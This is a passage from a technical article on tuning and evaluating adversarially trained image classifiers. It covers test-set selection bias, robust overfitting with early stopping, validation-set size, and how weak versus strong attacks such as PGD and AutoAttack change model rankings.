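| 100 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 3.97 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 5.12 | 2.29 |

The bias from choosing settings on the test set grows slowly with the number of candidates and much faster as the number of images shrinks. Tuning and reporting on the same subset of 1,000 test images, to save time on a slow attack, triples the bias compared with using the full test set.

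The correlation is easier to judge as a rate of disagreement, the share of images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For two models with the same accuracy p and correlation ρ, this share is 2p(1−p)(1−ρ). At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means they disagree on 10% of the images.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often ordinary classifiers agree. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. Twenty models from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images, but they were also 96.8% accurate, so the correlation is again about 0.6. At that correlation, the bias for 20 candidates on 10,000 images is 0.59 points. Adversarially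 trained models that differ in a single loss weight may well be more alike, which would make the bias smaller, so 0.4 to 0.6 points seems a fair guess.

These figures describe an unfavourable case. When one configuration is clearly better than the rest, it scores highest whichever images are in the set, and the bias almost disappears. The formula fits best when several configurations are about equally good, as with the weights in the RSLAD sweep.

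### What random seeds add

Training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same PGD-AT configuration ten times and got 50.80% robust accuracy with a spread of ±0.23 points. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of a smaller network under PGD-100. The attack's randomness matters much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, and each model's scores were nearly identical across seeds.

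Part of the spread between runs comes from the limited number of test images. If two runs disagree on 10% of 10,000 images, that alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, even if both models were equally accurate on new images. The rest of the spread comes from real differences between the trained models.

A search that trains each configuration once can't separate a good setting from a lucky seed. Suppose the true accuracy of repeated runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, in addition to the 0.22 points from the choice of images. The best of 20 equally good configurations would then score about 0.56 points above their average. Scoring the saved model on new images would remove about 0.31 of that. The other 0.25 is a real advantage of that saved model, but it would disappear after retraining with the same settings and a new seed. New images are therefore enough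 to support a claim about a saved model, but a claim about a method or a weight also needs new seeds.

### Robust overfitting makes the stopping epoch a setting

In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new examples usually improves or holds steady throughout training, so the choice of checkpoint matters little and many people keep the last one. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, however, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting them on new images.

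They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. The table gives their PGD-AT results as error rates, so lower is better. "Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Dataset | ε | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, end (%) | Clean error, best (%) | Clean error, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
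| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points. Someone watching only clean accuracy would see no problem and keep a late checkpoint. The ImageNet figures come from extra training of a public model and fluctuate a lot from epoch to epoch. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a 2025 paper, finds the effect on CIFAR-10 less pronounced when the permitted change is small (ε = 2/255) than when it is larger.

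Because the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 begins soon after a sudden cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lower the rate gradually. The error curves became smoother, but the models still overfitted, and their best checkpoints were worse than with a sudden cut. Wider networks reached lower robust error but also overfitted. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, helped somewhat. At well-chosen strengths, they gave final robust errors of 48.8% and 49.1%, compared with 46.9% for plain PGD-AT with early stopping.

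The best stopping epoch depends on other settings, especially the learning-rate schedule, so it has to be tuned separately for each configuration. A short schedule can sometimes replace early stopping. For a fast variant of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks, 50 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls gave a final robust error of 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But the number of epochs then needs tuning, because too few leave the model undertrained and too many cause overfitting again.

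### How early stopping changed the comparison with TRADES

Robust overfitting can make one training method look better than another when only their stopping rules differ. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which many people saw as a substantial advance over PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues found that the result depended on stopping early, at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the released code stops after 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the cut performed best on the test set. A fixed number of epochs in published code can therefore hide a choice that someone made using test data.

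They then chose the PGD-AT checkpoint on the test set as well. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, PGD-AT had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES figure. Under the slightly stronger PGD attack they used themselves, PGD-AT had a robust error of 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%. Without early stopping, the TRADES model ended training with a robust error of 50.6%.

This comparison is fair in that both methods had the same access to the test images, but equal performance under PGD does not show which method is more robust. Gowal and colleagues chose every checkpoint on separate validation images and then tested with a stronger set of attacks. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, 1.1 points above the PGD-AT average. That gap is almost five times the spread between PGD-AT runs. Gowal and colleagues note that this result contradicts Rice and colleagues. The two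 studies differ in training details as well as attacks, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. In both studies, the methods differ by much less than the robust accuracy either one loses when trained too long.

### Stopping on held-out training images

Rice and colleagues also tested whether the tuner needs the test set at all. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without their 1,000 held-out images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%. The best checkpoint according to the test set itself had 46.7%. (Both are higher than the 43.2% above because the network is smaller.)

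The 0.2-point difference combines two effects. The 46.7% is slightly optimistic because it is the minimum over many noisy test scores, and selecting on the validation images may have given a slightly worse checkpoint. Holding out 2% of the training data barely hurt the result. This is a single run, but the validation curve followed the test curve closely throughout training, which is better evidence than one pair of numbers.

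The result also suggests that choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflates the score very little. Rice and colleagues drew this conclusion but still urged researchers to use validation sets.

### What studies of test-set reuse found

Larger studies of ordinary classifiers support the same conclusion. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) collected a new test set by following the original procedure. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost some of their lead on the new images. Every model was less accurate on the new set, but the best models increased their lead. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to a small difference between the two sets of images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet and found no sign that CIFAR-10, probably the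 more heavily tuned of the two, suffered more from test-set reuse.

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tested for overfitting without collecting new images. They estimated a model's error a second time from slightly shifted versions of the test images, with weights that make the estimate unbiased when the model is independent of the test set. A large difference between the two estimates would indicate overfitting. Their method detected overfitting to the training set in every case they examined, but detected no overfitting to the ImageNet test set in two well-known networks. A test like this could easily miss a bias of a few tenths of a percentage point.

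Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measure the bias from selecting on test data most directly, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. In each search, they trained 30 random configurations, selected the best by validation score and the best by test score, and compared the test scores of the two. Because the validation and test sets were the same size and drawn at random from the same pool, the average difference is a good estimate of the selection bias.

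On CIFAR-10, with about 11,040 images in each set, the bias from tuning on the test set was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the network. Almost half of the searches showed no difference, nearly always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. The test-tuned models had no advantage on a separate set of 2,000 new images, where they averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned models averaged 86.16%. On RTE, a text benchmark with only about 509 test examples, the bias was between 1.3 and 2.8 points.

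These are clean accuracies, and those for CIFAR-10 are between 92% and 96%. Scores near 50% have about twice the standard error, so a similar search over robust accuracy might give a bias of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 points. That is a little below the 0.42 points calculated for 20 equal candidates, as expected, because random configurations differ in quality. This estimate is an extrapolation, since none of these studies measured the bias for a full search over adversarially trained models.

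Fregonara and colleagues also found that only 2 of 40 networks changed rank when all of them were tuned on the test set instead of a validation set. When a network was tuned on the test set and its rivals on a validation set, 18 of 40 moved up. Tuning all methods the same way therefore protects a comparison better than keeping one method's tuning off the test set. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) follows this logic. It describes early stopping on the test set as common practice and uses a validation set instead, but returns to the test set when comparing against published models that were stopped that way.

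A person who keeps adjusting a method after seeing each test score can fit the test set much more closely than random search, which ignores earlier results. Mania and colleagues note that a simple strategy of this kind can produce a bias on the order of √(K/n), or 4.5 points for 20 models and 10,000 images. The replication studies suggest that the bias in real research is far smaller than this worst case, but they cannot rule out a bias of half a point in a particular paper.

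The leak from the test set is too small to matter for most purposes, but it does matter when the claimed improvement is also small, as it often is for new distillation losses and loss weights.

### How many validation images a search needs

A thousand validation images are plenty for avoiding robust overfitting and too few for choosing between similar weights.

Two models tested on the same images should be compared image by image. If their accuracies are close and exactly one model is right on a share d of the n images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). At d = 10%, this is 1 point with 1,000 images and 0.45 points with 5,000. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first model is right on 55 and only the second is right on 45. The first leads by 1 point, but the standard error of that lead is also 1 point. If each model were tested on its own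 random set of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so a search should use the same validation images throughout.

The 8-point rise in error from robust overfitting is easy to detect with 1,000 images. Even if the early and late checkpoints give different results on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference is only 1.4 points. Picking the exact best epoch is harder, but neighbouring epochs are usually so similar that a small mistake makes little difference, as the 0.2-point result above suggests.

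The chance of picking the worse of two models is much higher when the true difference between them is small. The table assumes the two models disagree on 10% of images.

| True difference | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| 1 point | 16% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If two models disagree on 10% of images, a tuner would need about 16,000 images for a half-point difference to equal two standard errors, and CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000. CGARD's lead of 0.44 points would be about 1.4 standard errors on 10,000 images. If the models disagree on 20% of images, as a correlation of 0.6 implies, the tuner would need twice as many images.

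Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and used 1,024 validation images both to decide when to stop training and to choose between the two runs. The set is large enough to decide when to stop, but choosing between the runs with it is little better than chance, because two runs typically differ by about 0.3 points and the standard error is near 1 point. This does no harm because their final scores use the full test set.

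The trend across neighbouring settings can be more informative than the best setting alone. In a small sweep, Rice and colleagues set the learning rate after the first cut to 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.006, and got best robust errors of 49.3%, 47.8%, 46.7%, 46.1% and 46.0%. The 0.1-point difference between the last two is far too small to mean anything by itself, but the steady fall across the range is good evidence that 0.05 is too high and that the best value is probably at or below 0.01.

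A larger validation set leaves less data for training and takes longer to attack. Holding out 5,000 images removes a tenth of the training data. With PGD-10 training, attacking 1,000 images with PGD-20 after each epoch adds about 4% to the computation, while attacking 5,000 adds about 20%. A sensible compromise is to hold out 5,000 images, use 1,000 of them to choose each run's checkpoint, and attack all 5,000 only when comparing the leading configurations. The tuner can also repeat those few configurations with new seeds, since a larger validation set is no substitute for repeated runs.

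### Reporting the best and the last checkpoint

Many papers now report results for both the best and the last checkpoint, since a method can do well on one without doing well on the other. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added a loss term that makes the network's outputs similar on attacked versions of two differently augmented copies of an image. These are its AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where the best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

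| Method | Last checkpoint (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 40.43 | 47.63 |
| PGD-AT with consistency term | 48.57 | 49.05 |
| TRADES | 46.32 | 49.32 |
| TRADES with consistency term | 47.68 | 49.01 |

At the last checkpoint, the new term seems to raise PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 8.1 points. At the best checkpoint the gain is 1.4 points, so most of the apparent improvement comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. For TRADES, the term raises robust accuracy by 1.4 points at the last checkpoint but lowers it by 0.3 points at the best. A paper that reported only last-checkpoint results would greatly overstate the method's benefit for someone who already uses early stopping.

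The last-checkpoint result still has some value, because a method that doesn't overfit needs no careful stopping and lets its user train on all the data without a validation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this case for BETA-AT. With checkpoints chosen on held-out data, BETA-AT is about as robust as its rivals, but it is clearly ahead at the end of training because its accuracy does not fall.

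*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a recent alternative to the usual rule for updating a network's weights. Muon speeds up the early and middle stages of adversarial training, but robust overfitting can still leave the last checkpoint much worse than the best. The paper recommends stopping based on validation accuracy under every kind of attack the model should withstand. Stopping on clean accuracy, or on accuracy under just one kind of attack, could select the wrong checkpoint. *Don't stop me now* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary training, where the choice of validation measure in effect determines which model is selected.

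### Held-out images with a weak attack

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, followed most of this advice. They split CIFAR-10's training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation, and used accuracy under PGD-20 on 1,024 validation images to decide when to stop each run. They then chose the model from each sweep with the highest validation accuracy under APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack.

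They used this procedure to compare methods that try to move training images further from the decision boundary. One of the selected models scored 49.26% on the test set under APGD-CE but 0.13% under the full AutoAttack. Another, trained with a more elaborate method, DyART, scored 33.52% and 33.24%. Ranking the two by APGD-CE would put the model with almost no robustness about 16 points ahead. Selection bias cannot explain an error of this size, since picking the best of even 1,000 independent candidates on 1,000 images would inflate the score by only about 5 points. The validation images were free of leakage, but for the first model APGD-CE missed adversarial examples that the full AutoAttack found on about 49% of the test images.

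## Choosing the attack that ranks the candidates

Brooks and colleagues would have rejected the model with 0.13% robust accuracy if they had used AutoAttack to compare the candidates. But strong attacks take much longer to run, so someone with limited compute can try more configurations with a weak attack. How much the weak attack distorts the choice depends mainly on which settings the search varies.

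### What a strong attack costs

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) puts the computation AutoAttack requires at about 100 times that of PGD-20. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) counted passes through the network in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. AutoAttack took 42.0 million forward passes and 10.4 million backward passes (which compute gradients) to evaluate the TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. PGD-20 takes 0.2 million of each.

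If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images takes about 3.5% as long as 110 epochs of adversarial training with PGD-10. That makes it practical to run once per configuration but not on every checkpoint, since testing all 110 would take almost four times as long as the training. Testing them all with PGD-20 would add only 4% to the training time. In one-step adversarial training, however, a single AutoAttack test on 1,000 images can take longer than a 15-epoch training run.

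Bad candidates are also quick to reject, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it finds an adversarial example. The least robust model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.35% robust accuracy, took about an eighth as long to evaluate as the TRADES model.

### When a weak attack still ranks correctly

Let R be a model's true robust accuracy and g its attack gap under the selection attack. The expected scores of two candidates differ by

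(R₁ + g₁) − (R₂ + g₂) = (R₁ − R₂) + (g₁ − g₂)

If both models have the same gap, the weak attack ranks them correctly, apart from chance. It ranks them incorrectly when the less robust model's gap exceeds the other model's gap by more than the true difference in robustness.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) gives an example of a weak attack that ranks models well. It compares the CIFAR-10 accuracies of 6,466 adversarially trained network designs under PGD and under FGSM, a one-step attack. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.998. This is weaker evidence for FGSM than it seems, because clean accuracy also had a correlation of 0.985 with PGD accuracy. These designs differ enough that almost any measure would rank them similarly. FGSM and PGD also follow the same kind of gradient, so both can overestimate the same model's robustness.

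*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), an earlier benchmark of ordinarily trained networks, found a correlation of only 0.487 between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. Ordinary networks get almost nothing right under PGD at 8/255, so their order there is probably close to random. An attack can be too strong to rank a set of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoided AutoAttack in its main tests because the attack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

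The gap between PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy can vary widely across defences. Liu and colleagues attacked 35 published CIFAR-10 defences with 100 steps of PGD, split over four restarts. PGD accuracy was less than 2 points above AutoAttack accuracy for 27 of them, but between 18 and 51 points above it for four. One of those four ranked second under PGD, with 66.72%, and 33rd under AutoAttack, with 36.45%.

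Almost any second attack of a different kind would expose a 30-point gap, but small reversals are harder to notice. For example, a model trained with MART scored 0.19 points higher than one trained with ULAT under PGD, but 0.91 points lower under AutoAttack.

### Two settings that change the gap

Pang and colleagues scored their models under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, so their results show which settings change the gap between the two scores. The variant that lost 2.5 points under AutoAttack was one of three with a weakened training attack. Standard PGD-AT takes all its attack steps on every training image, while these variants stop soon after the network misclassifies the image. A tolerance sets how many further steps they take, and it rises by one at each of two chosen epochs. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

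| Epochs at which the tolerance rises | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference between attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PGD-AT) | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 5.07 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 | 6.05 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 | 7.18 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 | 6.94 |

If the two models disagree on 10% of the test images, the fall in accuracy under PGD-10, from 53.58% to 53.22%, is about one standard error, so PGD-10 barely separates them. The fall under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to 46.04%, is nearly eight standard errors. PGD-10 may also rank the three variants in the wrong order, since the variant with the lowest accuracy under PGD-10 has the highest under AutoAttack, but those differences are small and come from single runs.

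Label smoothing has a milder effect. It moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the other classes, so the network learns to be less confident. The table gives the accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, at five levels of smoothing. RayS is an attack that uses only the predicted label.

| Accuracy (%) | No smoothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
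| Clean | 86.07 | 85.96 | 86.09 | 85.99 | 86.19 |
| PGD-10 | 56.60 | 56.88 | 57.31 | 57.55 | 57.63 |
| AutoAttack | 52.19 | 52.74 | 53.00 | 52.70 | 52.71 |
| RayS | 60.07 | 59.99 | 60.28 | 61.00 | 60.64 |

Ranking by PGD-10 selects a smoothing value of 0.4, with an apparent gain of 1.03 points over no smoothing, but the same model gains only 0.52 points under AutoAttack. The best value under AutoAttack is 0.2, which gains 0.81 points, so the model chosen with PGD-10 is 0.29 points less robust than the best available.

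That loss is too small to prove that 0.2 is better than 0.4, but the trend is more informative. PGD-10 accuracy rises at every step, while AutoAttack accuracy stays between 52.7% and 53.0% from 0.1 onwards, so about half of the PGD-10 gain at 0.4 disappears under the stronger attack. On the smaller ResNet-18, both attacks select 0.3, with almost equal gains (0.76 and 0.73 points). Comparing the attacks only on the small network would therefore have given a tuner no reason to distrust PGD-10 on the large one.

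For other settings, PGD and AutoAttack rank the candidates in the same order. Replacing the usual optimizer, SGD with momentum, with Adam lowered accuracy by 4.7 points under PGD-10 and 4.5 under AutoAttack, and the three common weight decays also rank the same under both attacks. Settings that change the training attack or the network's confidence seem to be the riskiest to tune with PGD. These include the temperature and the weight γ in IAD, which raised PGD-20 accuracy by suspiciously large amounts, and may include one-step training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a model trained with a one-step attack scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of 8.9 points despite the 50 steps.

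### How well cheap runs predicted expensive ones

Mendes and colleagues tried to reduce the compute used by the training attack, which accounts for most of the total. Their grid included training with PGD-20, PGD-10, PGD-5 and FGSM at two attack bounds per dataset, so they could measure how well a configuration's error after training with a faster attack predicted its error after training with PGD-20.

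On ImageNet the correlation was above 0.95 for every faster method. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it was always above 0.8 for PGD-5 and PGD-10, and usually above 0.9. FGSM's correlation stayed above 0.9 on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it was around 0.7 with the smaller bound and fell as low as 0.53 with the larger one, probably because one-step training can collapse suddenly when the bound is large. In the ImageNet runs, the median reduction in training time was 54% with FGSM, 42% with PGD-5 and 28% with PGD-10.

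They then used these low-compute runs in taKG, a search method that chooses at each step which configuration to try and how much compute to give it. taKG could vary both the number of epochs and the number of PGD steps. On SVHN, it found an equally good configuration 2.1 times as fast as when it could vary only the epochs. The speed-up was 1.28 times on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 the search took 22 hours instead of 32. Varying only the PGD steps worked worse than varying only the epochs.

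These correlations support using low-compute runs to discard poor configurations, but not to choose between good ones. If robust accuracy varied across the grid with a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.95 would still leave a typical prediction error of about 3 points, which is larger than most differences tuners care about. Mendes and colleagues also didn't use AutoAttack, so a configuration that does well only against PGD would score well however much compute the runs used.

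### Attacks that favour opposite settings

Changing a setting can improve robustness to one attack and reduce it to another. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and tested them against attackers who cannot see the network's weights. Their transfer attack builds adversarial examples on ten substitute models and applies them to the target. Their query attack is Square Attack with 500 queries. These are some of their results for a single network.

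| Learning rate | Clean (%) | Transfer attack (%) | Query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |

Tuning against the transfer attack would select a learning rate of 0.0002, while tuning against the query attack would select 0.08, which is 400 times as high. Zimmer and Karame attribute the difference to smoothness. A high learning rate tends to produce a network whose gradients change slowly from one input to the next, so a query attack has to alter the input more to flip the label. But the substitute models used in the transfer attack are usually smooth too, and adversarial examples transfer more easily between two smooth models.

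They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for searches with more than one goal, to look for a compromise. It favours configurations that no other configuration beats on every goal, and combines their settings to make new candidates. The goals were clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies, so resisting only one attack did not raise a model's score. After 100 configurations, the best single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Their earlier sweeps averaged 92%, 8% and 28% on the same three measures.

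The gain against the transfer attack is real, but the 2-point gain against the query attack is little more than one standard error on 1,000 images. An ensemble of five networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, did better, with 62% and 44% respectively. Adversarial training still beat the tuned single network by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack. The study therefore doesn't help much in choosing a learning rate for adversarial training, but it clearly shows the risk of ranking models with one kind of attack when the threat model allows several.

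Taking the lower of two accuracies can still overestimate robustness, since the attacks may succeed on different images. If each attack leaves half the images correctly classified, the share classified correctly under both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. A search that uses two attacks should follow AutoAttack and count only the images that are classified correctly under both.

### PGD settings that change the result

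The name "PGD" does not specify the step size, the number of steps or the size of the permitted change, and studies from 2026 show how much each can matter.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small network that detects phishing links and found that ten-step PGD seemed weaker than FGSM. Accuracy averaged over a range of attack sizes was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. They traced the difference to PGD's step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.1, but the largest permitted change was 0.3, which FGSM can make in one step. The number of steps times the step size should comfortably exceed the largest permitted change. An iterative attack that does worse than a one-step attack is almost certainly badly configured.

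The number of attack steps can greatly change a network's measured robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier added on top, and measured what share of correctly classified images were still classified correctly after an attack. For one network, ViT-B/16, the share was 60.1% after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another network lost only 2 points. Four adversarially trained networks, tested separately, lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps. However, the permitted change to each image was small for networks that robust, so this doesn't prove that 10 steps are always enough for adversarially trained models.

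The attack should also use the limit from the threat model. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a limit of 0.1, and another with a limit of 0.2. When the attack's limit was 0.1, their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. At 0.2, they were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule points out that the loss curves during an attack are nearly the same for both networks, and concludes that such curves are a poor guide to robustness. However, the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the robust accuracies are also close.

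### Comparing the options

The table gives rough costs per image for a CIFAR-10 model with about 53% robust accuracy, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Selection attack | Cost per image (forward passes) |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 60 |
| PGD-20 with two different losses | 120 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 190 |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | up to 500 |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 720 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1,500 |
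| AutoAttack | 6,300 |

**PGD with several losses.** Changing the loss usually helps more than adding steps. On eight adversarially trained models with published weights, Croce and Hein found that accuracy under APGD-CE was 2.2 to 4.1 points above AutoAttack accuracy, while accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR was at most 0.24 points above it. The second gap is smaller and varies less between models, so it is less likely to change their ranking. Adding a second loss does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though. Liu and colleagues used PGD with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's score with its highest rival's, and still overstated the robust accuracy of four models by 18 points or more.

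A tuner can run AutoAttack on about 100 images with the compute that PGD-20 needs for 10,000. If two models disagree on 10% of those 100 images, the standard error of the difference in their robust accuracy is 3 points. That is too large to separate close candidates, but small enough to reveal a gap of 20 points. Targeted APGD-DLR is a better compromise. Running it on 5,000 validation images adds about 4% to the compute of a 110-epoch PGD-AT run.

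Attacks that need less compute than AutoAttack may rank models just as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40, which gave accuracies about 0.5 points above the RobustBench leaderboard. If the difference is about the same for every model, it does not harm the ranking. The minimum-margin attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in about 3% of the time. Adaptive Auto Attack, from Liu and colleagues, finds which starting directions work against a particular model and gradually stops attacking the hardest images. It gave slightly lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack on all the models tested, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes on most of them.

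Square Attack, a query-based attack, is too weak to rank adversarially trained models alone, but it is a useful check on PGD. On the same eight models from Croce and Hein, it left accuracy 4.3 to 7.3 points higher than APGD-CE did. So if Square Attack gives a lower accuracy than PGD, PGD is probably failing on that model. A few hundred images are enough to notice a large difference.

The attack used to rank the candidates should not estimate gradients from its queries. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, with ZOO, a query-based attack that estimates gradients by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. Averaged over attack sizes, accuracy was 0.98 under ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's gradient estimates were almost all zero, and raising the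 number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference.

### A cheap shortlist and a strong final ranking

Ranking in two stages combines the low cost of PGD with the reliability of a stronger attack. A fixed shortlist, such as the top three under PGD, can leave out the best model if its gap is unusually small. A simple stopping rule avoids this:

1. Choose one checkpoint per configuration with PGD, and sort the configurations by PGD accuracy.
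2. Run the strong attack on the first configuration, and count an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks.
3. Go down the list in the same way, keeping the highest accuracy found under the strong attack.
4. Stop when the next configuration's PGD accuracy is below that value.

The rule never discards the best of these checkpoints on the images used, because adding a second attack can only lower a model's accuracy. Five of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 models, ranked by PGD-10 accuracy, show how it works. The first, trained with label smoothing of 0.3, has 54.34% accuracy under PGD-10 and 49.24% under AutoAttack. Standard PGD-AT has 53.58% and 48.51%, and the variant with a weakened training attack has 53.22% and 46.04%. The fourth model, trained with Adam, has 48.87% under PGD-10, which is already below the first model's 49.24% under AutoAttack. Neither it nor the fifth model,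 at 46.58% under PGD-10, can be the best, so the tuner needs three AutoAttack runs instead of five.

The rule saves little compute when all the candidates are close. If earlier tests suggest that AutoAttack always lowers accuracy by at least 4 points, the tuner can stop as soon as the next candidate's PGD accuracy is less than 4 points above the best AutoAttack accuracy. That would also remove the third model in this example, but an unusual configuration could break the assumption. When the candidates come from 110-epoch PGD-AT runs, it is simpler to run the strong attack on every configuration's chosen checkpoint, since that adds only a few percent to the total compute.

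Huang and colleagues tested another way to decide which models need the strong attack. In their pool, accuracy under 10 steps had almost no relation to how much a model would lose at 200 steps (a Spearman correlation of −0.006). They had more success with a measure called drift:

drift = (margin lost under PGD-10 − margin lost in one step) / margin loss predicted by the gradient

The margin is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Drift is the extra reduction in margin that PGD-10 achieves over a single step, divided by the reduction predicted from the gradient at the clean image. If the predicted reduction is 4, a single step achieves 3, and PGD-10 achieves 5, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. A large drift means that PGD reduced the margin further by leaving the direction of the first gradient, and more steps may well reduce it again. A model's median drift across images had a correlation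 of 0.811 with the accuracy it later lost. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points at 200 steps. If there were time to test only 11 networks at 200 steps, choosing the 11 with the highest drift would find 11 of those 17, while choosing the 11 with the highest accuracy would find 5, about as many as a random choice.

Drift is worth recording during a PGD test because it takes almost no extra computation. But there is little evidence yet that it helps in a search over adversarially trained models. The four that Huang and colleagues tested showed no loss of robustness for drift to predict. Drift measured with one loss function also may not reveal a weakness that appears only under another.

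## When tuning favours masked gradients

A model has masked gradients when its gradients mislead gradient-based attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts such defences into three types: some break the gradient computation, some randomise it, and some chain so many network evaluations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Adversarial training uses none of these mechanisms, but it can produce weights that have the same effect. A hyperparameter search that scores networks with a gradient-based attack is then more likely to select the affected network.

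### Why a search finds masked models

A search that ranks models by accuracy under a weak attack maximises R + g, where R is true robust accuracy and g is the attack gap. A one-point increase in either raises a model's score by the same amount, so the ranking depends more on whichever varies more between candidates.

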